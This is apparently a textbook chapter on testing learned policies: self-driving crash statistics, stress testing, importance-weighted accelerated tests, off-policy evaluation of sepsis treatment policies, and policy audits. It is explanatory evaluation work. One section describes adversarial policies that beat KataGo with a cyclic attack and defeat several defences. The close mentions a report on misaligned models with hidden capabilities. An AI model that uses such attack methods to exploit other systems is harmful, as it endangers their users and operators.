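In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

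A fleet with half the human death rate would probably still fail this test, because it would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

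The formula assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive. Thomas (2016) points out in the mailing-list post *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that comparing the cars with human drivers requires the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers face. The formula also assumes a fixed policy, but retraining produces a new one.

It also ignores what engineers knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, treats failure-free miles as adding to the confidence engineers already have from a car's design and earlier checks. This is more realistic, but the result depends heavily on their initial confidence.

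### Finding a failure takes fewer tests than measuring its rate

Simulated trips cost less than real ones, but finding a failure by choosing trips at random can still take too long. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed this with policies for driving a simulated car round a track and keeping a simulated humanoid upright. The typical humanoid policy fell once in about 110,000 episodes. By the rule above, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, whereas training took fewer than 300,000.

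Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The finished policy failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, their program drew many starting conditions at random and tested the one with the highest predicted risk.

In the median case, the method found a failure in 5 driving episodes instead of about 1,000, and in 33 humanoid episodes instead of 110,000. The team calculated these reductions as factors of 198 and 3,100. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

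Random testing also made it hard to choose between policies. When the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 never failed under random testing, so the results gave no basis for ranking those 36. With the predictor, the team selected a version that failed less than a third as often.

The method relies on the finished policy failing in ways related to its earlier failures. Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was less reliable. One humanoid policy had learned to handle all of those conditions but still fell under others.

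### Adaptive stress testing

Uesato and colleagues' program chose only how an episode began. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning algorithm (the tester) interferes at every step, looking for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. With one pedestrian, it works like this:

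1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian in their starting positions.
2. The tester chooses the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and adds errors to the car's measurements of her position and velocity.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian. The car's software receives the distorted measurements and decides how hard to brake or accelerate.
4. The simulator reports how unusual the tester's choices were and whether the car has hit the pedestrian.
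5. The tester receives a reward. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there is a collision or time runs out, and then a new episode begins.

The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits the pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out with them } d \text{ metres apart} \\ -\ln(1 + M) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ measures, roughly in standard deviations, how far the tester's choices are from the expected behaviour. The expected pedestrian keeps walking at the same velocity, and the expected sensor makes no errors. A choice three standard deviations away costs 1.4, while ending the episode 2 metres from a collision costs 12,000. The tester therefore learns to cause collisions first and to make them less far-fetched second.

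Koren and colleagues used a car they knew was unsafe to see whether the search would expose the problem. The car ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, and the tester exploited this by having pedestrians move quickly off the kerb. The search returns a sequence of movements and sensor errors that engineers can replay.

A search using this reward can identify the wrong failure as the most likely one. Suppose one collision requires a single disturbance of four standard deviations, and another requires four disturbances of one standard deviation each. The reward subtracts 1.6 for the first and 2.8 for the second, so the first scores higher. But under the bell-shaped distribution that the team assumed for pedestrians and sensors, the second is about 400 times as likely. Using the logarithm of the actual probability as the reward avoids this error, because adding logarithms is equivalent to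 multiplying probabilities.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used that version to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for encounters in which two planes came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The tester couldn't see the software's internal state. It controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so replaying the seeds reproduced the same encounter. The team also ran ACAS X alongside the system it was meant to replace, looking for encounters that only ACAS X handled badly. They reported the results to the developers, and ACAS X later became the international standard. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships' control systems.

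Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. The combined probability of all failures can be much higher. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a billion and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the chance that one of them occurs is about five in a million.

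The search also needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and it can settle on one failure when a more likely one exists, or find none at all. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a tester rewarded for likely choices may learn to make only likely choices. The distance term in the crosswalk reward guards against this by rewarding near misses, but engineers can't always define a near miss. Koren and Kochenderfer's alternative search algorithm found collisions without rewarding near misses. A search that finds no failures is still weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed failures that exist.

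### Estimating a rate from deliberately difficult tests

Engineers can't read a failure rate directly from tests chosen to be dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for the choice by giving each test a weight. If situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate over $n$ tests is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

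where $C_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone runs into the road on one trip in 1,000, and the car hits that person 1% of the time. If the car never crashes otherwise, it crashes on one trip in 100,000. Engineers run 10,000 simulated trips and make someone run out on half of them. They see about 50 crashes, and weight each one by the real frequency of someone running out divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Seeing 50 crashes under ordinary conditions would take about 5 million trips.

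The weights can't correct for a danger that the tests leave out. Suppose the car also meets a stopped lorry in low sun on one trip in 10,000 and hits it 20% of the time. The true crash rate is then three in 100,000. If the tests never include the lorry, the estimate stays at one in 100,000. Repeating the tests makes engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

Including the lorry too rarely is almost as bad, because the method, though correct on average, will almost always be wrong in any one use. If the lorry appears in one test in 100,000, there is a 98% chance that 10,000 tests will include no crash with it, in which case the estimate will again be about one in 100,000. In the other 2% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 10 pushes the estimate to more than 30 times the true rate.

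The fastest way to find a failure is to keep testing the situation most likely to cause one. Uesato and colleagues show that to estimate how often failures occur, engineers should instead choose each situation in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, it should get 10 times as many tests. Nobody knows the failure probabilities in advance, so engineers use predictions and still run some tests in situations that look safe.

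### Accelerated driving tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) builds importance sampling into the simulated traffic around a self-driving car. Most of the time, the surrounding cars behave like those in records of real driving. At selected moments, a learned policy makes the most threatening car perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a chosen probability. If a real driver would cut in with probability 0.001 and the simulated one does so with probability 0.1, the trip's weight in the estimate falls to 0.01. A second such manoeuvre reduces it to 0.0001.

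The policy is rewarded for making the crash estimate more precise rather than for causing as many crashes as possible. One alternative training method produced more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues also removed the moments when no crash was near, more than 99% of all time steps, from the training data so that the policy could learn from the remaining few.

The table compares how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

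| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m trips | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km trips | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

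On the two-lane highway, ordinary traffic produced 1.58 crashes per 10 million trips. Estimating the rate this precisely requires about 30 crashes, which takes about 190 million trips. The track tests used a real Lincoln with open-source driving software. Feng and colleagues added virtual cars to the Lincoln's view of the road, so it could brake for them without putting anyone at risk.

The best evidence for the method comes from the two-lane highway, where the team also simulated 234 million ordinary trips. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated tests, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from the ordinary trips within the precision of the experiment. The same check was impractical on the test tracks because it would take more than 20 million real trips.

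The speed-up applies only to some dangers. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving scenario: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They varied mainly the road geometry and the surrounding vehicles. They left environmental conditions, such as the low sun in the lorry example, for later work. Any error in the model of ordinary drivers also carries over into the estimate.

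More recent work tries to correct the simulator's predictions during the search. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), from MIT and NVIDIA, combines many easy-to-run simulated tests with a few on the target system, the one engineers care about. Failures in simulation often don't occur in the target system, so the method learns how the two differ and uses this to choose the next test on the target system. It also favours situations unlike those already tested. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. This gain isn't directly comparable to the thousandfold speed-ups above, because it measures failures found in the target system, while they measure tests saved in estimating a crash rate.

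### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go still had weaknesses after millions of games against themselves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo but lost to human amateurs. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

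Their most effective strategy is the cyclic attack. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, although a novice can learn to avoid it. Human experts have copied the attack to beat several Go programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training games. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds in which they trained an opponent and then trained KataGo to beat it. Both defences worked well against the opponents they were built for, so the team trained new ones:

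| Defence | New opponent's strategy | Search steps per move by the defended program | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | A long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

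The opponent that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. More search reduced that attack's success rate to 4% at 4,096 steps, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. But the opponent in the third row still won 42% of its games when the program searched 16 times as many steps.

Tseng and colleagues' third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Cyclic attacks beat that program too. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets little incentive to explore the positions these attacks create.

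In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report better results from a network that mixes the two designs. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 games from the original attack, and KataGo's defences had also done well against old attacks. A stronger test would train a new opponent against the mixed network. KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026. Its developers report stronger play, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that the change removed the weakness.

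Results from other games are similar. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that existing defences in the strategy game StarCraft II failed once the attackers retrained. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that takes away some of a player's legal moves, mainly in poker. The adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531 states. Random removal therefore underestimated the worst case by more in the larger game. The players didn't recover with further training. In security tests on a simulated humanoid robot, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) likewise found that defences fixed particular failures but later attacks got around those defences.

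KataGo's 97% loss rate was against a trained opponent and doesn't carry over to ordinary games, where these rings almost never appear, so importance sampling would give games with them a tiny weight. That weighting is appropriate for accidents, but not for failures that someone wants to cause. Once people learned the cyclic attack, they could use it whenever they liked, so its frequency in old games was no longer relevant. A company whose cars face pranksters or thieves therefore needs to report adversarial test results separately from its accident rate.

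### Choosing the scenarios

Companies and regulators often test policies against a catalogue of scenarios drawn from crash reports, driving records and experts' suggestions. The share of scenarios a car passes doesn't measure how often it will fail on the road, because some scenarios occur far more often than others. Suppose one car fails 10 of 1,000 scenarios, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. It will fail about once in 10 million miles. Another car fails only one of the scenarios, but that one occurs every 1,000 miles. The second car scores higher, 99.9% against 99%, but fails 10,000 times as often.

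*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that engineers generally have to test self-driving cars on easier versions of each scenario as well as the hardest, although testing only the hardest is enough for much conventional hardware. A car might brake hard for a cyclist 15 metres ahead but calculate that it has room to overtake one at 25 metres, and hit her.

A fixed catalogue also becomes less informative once developers train on it. The policy may learn to handle those scenarios but not similar ones, as the humanoid policy did with its old starting conditions. Testers can keep some scenarios secret and run a new search after each retraining. They should keep old failures in the catalogue, because retraining can bring them back.

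The estimated failure rate also depends on what someone decides to count as a failure. If only collisions count, the estimate will leave out cases where a car frightens people off a crossing, whichever sampling method is used.

### A low overall rate and a high rate for one group

Suppose a car passes a million pedestrians, of whom 10,000 use wheelchairs. It injures one in 100,000 of the people on foot, or about 10 people, and one in 2,000 of the wheelchair users, or 5 people. The overall rate of about 15 injuries per million meets a limit of 20 per million, but the rate for wheelchair users is 500 per million, 50 times the rate for everyone else.

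Showing that the overall injury rate is below 20 per million encounters takes about 150,000 encounters without an injury. Showing the same for wheelchair users takes about 150,000 injury-free encounters with them, which means about 15 million encounters in ordinary traffic. Simulation can supply these encounters faster, if the simulated wheelchair users move like real ones.

Accelerated testing doesn't solve this automatically. With the square-root rule, wheelchair users would appear in only about 7% of the tests, although they suffer a third of the injuries. This allocation is efficient for estimating the overall rate, but engineers who want a similarly precise estimate for wheelchair users have to give that group more tests.

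The human benchmark is also an average over groups. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcyclists die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles, some 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and increase the distance self-driving cars have to cover to show that they match it. Kalra and Paddock keep motorcyclists in, partly because some might switch to self-driving cars. Someone comparing a self-driving car with an ordinary car could reasonably leave them out.

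### How safe is safe enough

A well-run test can establish, with a stated confidence, that one version of a policy fails less often than a stated rate, provided that situations occur as often as the testers assumed. Kalra and Paddock distinguish the question of how safe self-driving cars are from the question of how safe they should be before people can buy them. In *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles*, a reporter from Inverse asked how much data would be enough, and Paddock replied, "It goes back to what's important to people."

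Choosing the confidence level involves a value judgment. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for individual components. At that level, a fleet would pass after 64 million miles without a death, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time. At 99%, the required distance rises to about 420 million miles, and such a fleet would pass only 1% of the time. The stricter test keeps a larger share of dangerous fleets off the road, but it also delays fleets that are safer than human drivers, who continue to cause deaths in the meantime.

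The same choice arises for each group. A regulator that sets only an overall limit would approve the car that injures one wheelchair user in 2,000. A regulator that sets a separate limit for wheelchair users would keep the car off the road until its makers fixed the problem, and everyone who would have been safer with it would have to wait.

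## Checking a policy against past records: the sepsis case

Engineers can model a car's brakes well enough to test a driving policy on a computer, but nobody can predict nearly as well how a patient with sepsis will respond to another litre of fluid. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls dangerously. Intensive care doctors treat the low blood pressure with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give and when.

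A hospital can't let a learned policy try doses on patients to find out which work. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) says that researchers need evidence that a new strategy may be better than current practice before trying it on patients. Hospitals have records of thousands of patients whom doctors treated in different ways, and off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed.

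### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, with this specification:

| Part of the specification | Choice |
|---|---|
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs already given |
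| Action space | 25 combinations: five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, with "none" as the lowest level of each |
| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours |
| Reward | +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and nothing in between |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Constraint | Only treatments that doctors gave fairly often in that state |

The team counted how often patients moved from one state to another under each treatment, then computed the treatment with the highest expected return in each state. They did this 500 times with different groupings of patients and kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound. They then evaluated that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units. Those records didn't include survival at 90 days, so the team used survival to the end of the hospital stay.

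The policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, but it recommended vasopressors more often (30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%). Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to its recommendations.

A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% died in hospital. Halving deaths by changing the doses of two familiar kinds of drug would be an extraordinary advance, so the estimate's reliability matters a great deal.

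### How ten thousand histories become ten

Off-policy evaluation can use the same kind of importance weights that correct accelerated driving tests. A patient's history contains many treatment decisions. Each decision has a ratio, which is the probability of the treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. The history's weight is the product of these ratios.

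Suppose the new policy always picks a single treatment, and doctors chose that treatment half the time. Each matching decision doubles the history's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. After ten steps, one history in 1,024 still has any weight on average, or about 10 out of 10,000. After 14 steps, about the average length in the Boston data, fewer than one of the 10,000 is expected to remain.

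The weights of the surviving histories can also be very uneven. The effective sample size allows for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of history $i$. If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, it is about 4, because that one patient determines half of the estimate.

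Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened version of their policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every history then gets some weight, but often very little. If doctors were equally likely to choose either of two treatments, a history with one mismatch would get about 1/2,400 of the weight of a history with none. In the example with ten steps, about 98 histories have exactly one mismatch, and their combined weight is about 4% of the weight of a single full match.

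Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured the problem on similar data from the same hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under a learned policy. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 did. With 25 patients and a death rate of 21%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, larger than any plausible benefit from better dosing. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients.

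### What each estimator assumes

Statisticians have several ways to get more information from the same records. Suppose 100 patients each face a single treatment decision. Doctors give a drug to 50 of them at random, and 40 of those 50 survive. The goal is to estimate what share would survive if all 100 got the drug.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total of the weights instead of by the number of patients. Here it gives 40/50, or 80%. This method is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimates always stay within the range of observed outcomes. With the unweighted version, Gottesman and colleagues got values on the sepsis data that were many orders of magnitude beyond the possible range of ±100.

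A model-based estimate instead uses a model learned from the records to predict outcomes, as a learned simulator does. If the model wrongly predicts 90% survival with the drug, the estimate will also be 90%.

A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using the model's weighted errors on real patients. The model predicted that 45 of the 50 treated patients would survive, and 40 did. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so the correction is 2 × (40 − 45)/100, or −10 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

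| Estimator | What has to be right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | The estimated probability that doctors would choose each treatment | Few usable histories |
| Model-based | The model of how patients respond | Errors that more precise calculation won't reveal |
| Doubly robust | Either of the above | Can be inaccurate when histories are few and the model is poor |

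All three also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

On the sepsis data, the model-based method estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. With the discount factor Gottesman and colleagues used, a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50, unless it also shortened patients' stays. The weighted doubly robust method rated the learned policy above the doctors' decisions, but its estimate retained some of the model's upward bias. When the team used weights without a model, the uncertainty grew and the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared.

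### Bad policies with good scores

One way to check an evaluation method is to give it a policy that should do badly. Gottesman and colleagues tried a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and it appeared to be the best when evaluated with weights alone. This happened because the only histories that match the policy are those of patients who needed neither treatment and were less ill to begin with.

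They found a similar flaw in plots of mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses. These plots are typically U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree, and the AI Clinician's developers offered one as evidence. But policies that chose doses at random, or gave none, also produced U-shaped curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the patients whose doses differ most from the recommendation are mostly the very sick.

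Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments themselves in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in the original results, too, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They then trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour steps. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, but it advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

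Jeter and colleagues criticized the specification as well as the evaluation. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four-hour step, the average for that step can look normal. The algorithm may then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Rewarding only survival gives it no direct incentive to learn how the drugs affect blood pressure.

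The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They described their work as a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses to patients. They also reasonably objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, shown a single patient, and excluded all patients for whom the hard decision was whether to start a drug at all. They defended the survival reward by citing trials in which better short-term measurements did not lead to better survival, and sometimes led to worse. They agreed that four-hour steps were coarse.

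Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the weights select the healthiest patients when the policy being scored is to give no drugs. They denied that this explains the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the weights could still favour unusual patients in some other way. The number of patient histories behind the estimate, and how ill those patients were, would be better evidence than average doses.

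The reply contains two further checks. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The policy's advice therefore had some precedent in most states, but 5% is far below the 50% in the example above, which already left almost no usable histories. The developers also ran their model with the doctors' policy and obtained a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. As with any simulator, this match doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate for a policy selected for its high score.

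### Small changes in the specification

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much such policies depend on choices that different researchers could reasonably make differently. They trained neural networks on records of 7,956 sepsis patients, using a different algorithm from the AI Clinician's, and changed one part of the set-up at a time:

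| Change | Effect on the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the state | Recommends vasopressors at every step |
| Four-hour instead of one-hour steps | Recommends vasopressors 40% more often |
| Reward long-term outcomes instead of short-term changes in the risk of death | Recommends high fluid doses more often |
| A different, equally standard network for summarising the history | Recommends fluids much more often |
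| A different random starting point | Changes the vasopressor doses, with a similar estimated value |

Lu and colleagues can explain only the first result with any confidence. The harm from too much fluid or vasopressor builds up over time, and doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. If the state doesn't record earlier doses, patients who receive more of either treatment seem to benefit from it. The AI Clinician's variables included earlier treatment, so this criticism applies to other sepsis policies.

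The last row of the table is more troubling for off-policy evaluation, because several policies that would treat patients differently had about the same score, so the score could not be used to choose between them. Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar when they grouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

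Sun later compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. One- and two-hour steps gave the best overall performance and stability in one of two training set-ups. This supports Jeter and colleagues' doubts about four-hour steps, although the ranking changed with the set-up and also depends on off-policy evaluation.

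### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) addresses a much narrower problem. Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may then add a second, vasopressin. Each hour, the learned policy decides only whether to start vasopressin or wait. Its reward combines survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply) and the norepinephrine dose.

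The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The policy scored higher than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the policy's recommendation.

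This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had, because a yes-or-no choice is easier to compare than 25 combinations of doses, and the team tested the result in several ways. Some of those tests show that the result is fragile. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the apparent benefit from 19% to 9%, and the margin of error then included no benefit. Of the patients for whom both the doctors and the policy chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the policy recommended.

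The records also left out the source of each infection and how soon doctors removed it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded influence linked by a factor of 1.46 to both matching care and survival could account for the whole association, even if the policy's timing made no difference. A prompt, attentive medical team could plausibly have an effect of that size.

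Adding vasopressin usually lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so the reward for lower norepinephrine doses favours vasopressin whether or not the patient is better off. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study for intensive-care doctors, points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test this policy's timing, so they don't refute it. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses the policy to treat patients.

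### From records to patients

The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in stages. According to Veeva's trial listing, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, the software would first run in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Later the team would display the advice to see whether doctors found it acceptable. A second study was to follow 64 patients in real time. Its registry entry, reproduced in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, dates from February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

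A shadow test can reveal faults that don't show up in past records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the decision. It can't show whether patients would live longer under the policy, because it doesn't change anyone's treatment.

Randomisation can show that. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, uses the hospital's record system to assign about 300 patients at random to early or usual vasopressin. It tests early treatment in general, not the learned policy, and is too small to detect a modest effect on mortality. If 40% of patients normally die, detecting a fall to 36% would take about 2,300 patients in each group.

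Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of decision support in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026) and observed that most studies in the field develop models without testing them prospectively. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) applies language models to sepsis treatment, but it too evaluates them on past records. It reports diagnostics for the weights, as Gottesman and colleagues had recommended.

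### What past records can and cannot settle

Records are most informative about policies that stay close to past practice. Suppose doctors chose each of two treatments half the time at each of ten steps, and a new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. The weights then vary only slightly, and 10,000 histories have an effective sample size of about 6,800. If the policy always chooses the first treatment, the effective sample size falls to about 10. Gottesman and colleagues therefore suggest policies that offer doctors several reasonable options instead of one, which also leaves room for the doctors' judgment.

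Even a large effective sample doesn't help if the records omit something that doctors could see. Suppose half the patients look frail in a way that nobody writes down. Of these patients, 40% die, compared with 10% of the others, and a drug makes no difference to either group. Doctors give it to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. As a result, 34% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. By all three estimators, withholding the drug from everyone would appear to cut mortality from 25% to 16%, and adding more records would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

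Researchers also can't use past records to evaluate treatments that doctors never tried. Nearly all of the sickest patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data received aggressive treatment, and many died. Because the algorithm had almost no examples of such patients going untreated, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for them. Limiting a policy to common treatments prevents this mistake, but it also rules out any better treatment that nobody has used.

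Records also can't determine what the treatment should aim for. The AI Clinician's reward is the same, +100, for a patient who goes home well and one who survives with severe brain damage. Lu and colleagues varied the weights that the reward gave to survival time and to the patient's condition at the end of the stay, and the recommended doses changed. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on how survivors later functioned or thought, so they couldn't have included this in the reward.

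Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep them alive. That was sensible for training a policy to help people survive. But some patients in intensive care would rather be comfortable than live a few weeks longer, and a policy rewarded for survival would still recommend whatever gave them the best chance of being alive on day 90.

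## Auditing what a trained policy does

The sepsis studies estimated how well a policy would perform on average. A policy audit, which compares a policy's behaviour with a stated claim or standard, can address narrower questions, such as whether a self-driving taxi gives way to wheelchair users as often as to other pedestrians.

### The procedure

Suppose a city wants an answer to that question about the taxis on its streets. Its auditors would work through these steps:

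1. State the claim precisely enough for evidence to refute it. "The taxi is fair" is too vague. "At marked crossings, version 4.2 of the software gives way to wheelchair users as often as to people on foot" is testable.
2. Secure access to what the test requires, such as the software and a simulator, and ask what the company is withholding.
3. Choose the situations. A random sample of real crossings shows how often a problem occurs, while a search for difficult crossings is better at finding problems.
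4. Set the comparison, which could be another group of people, an earlier version, a human driver or a legal limit.
5. Run the test on the version named in the claim, having fixed the measure beforehand so that nobody can choose one to suit the results.
6. Quantify the uncertainty.
7. Report the result along with the version, the kind of access and any evidence that the auditors couldn't see or can't publish.

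Auditors usually have to split up a broad claim before they can assess it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, into eight claims that reviewers can accept or reject separately. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

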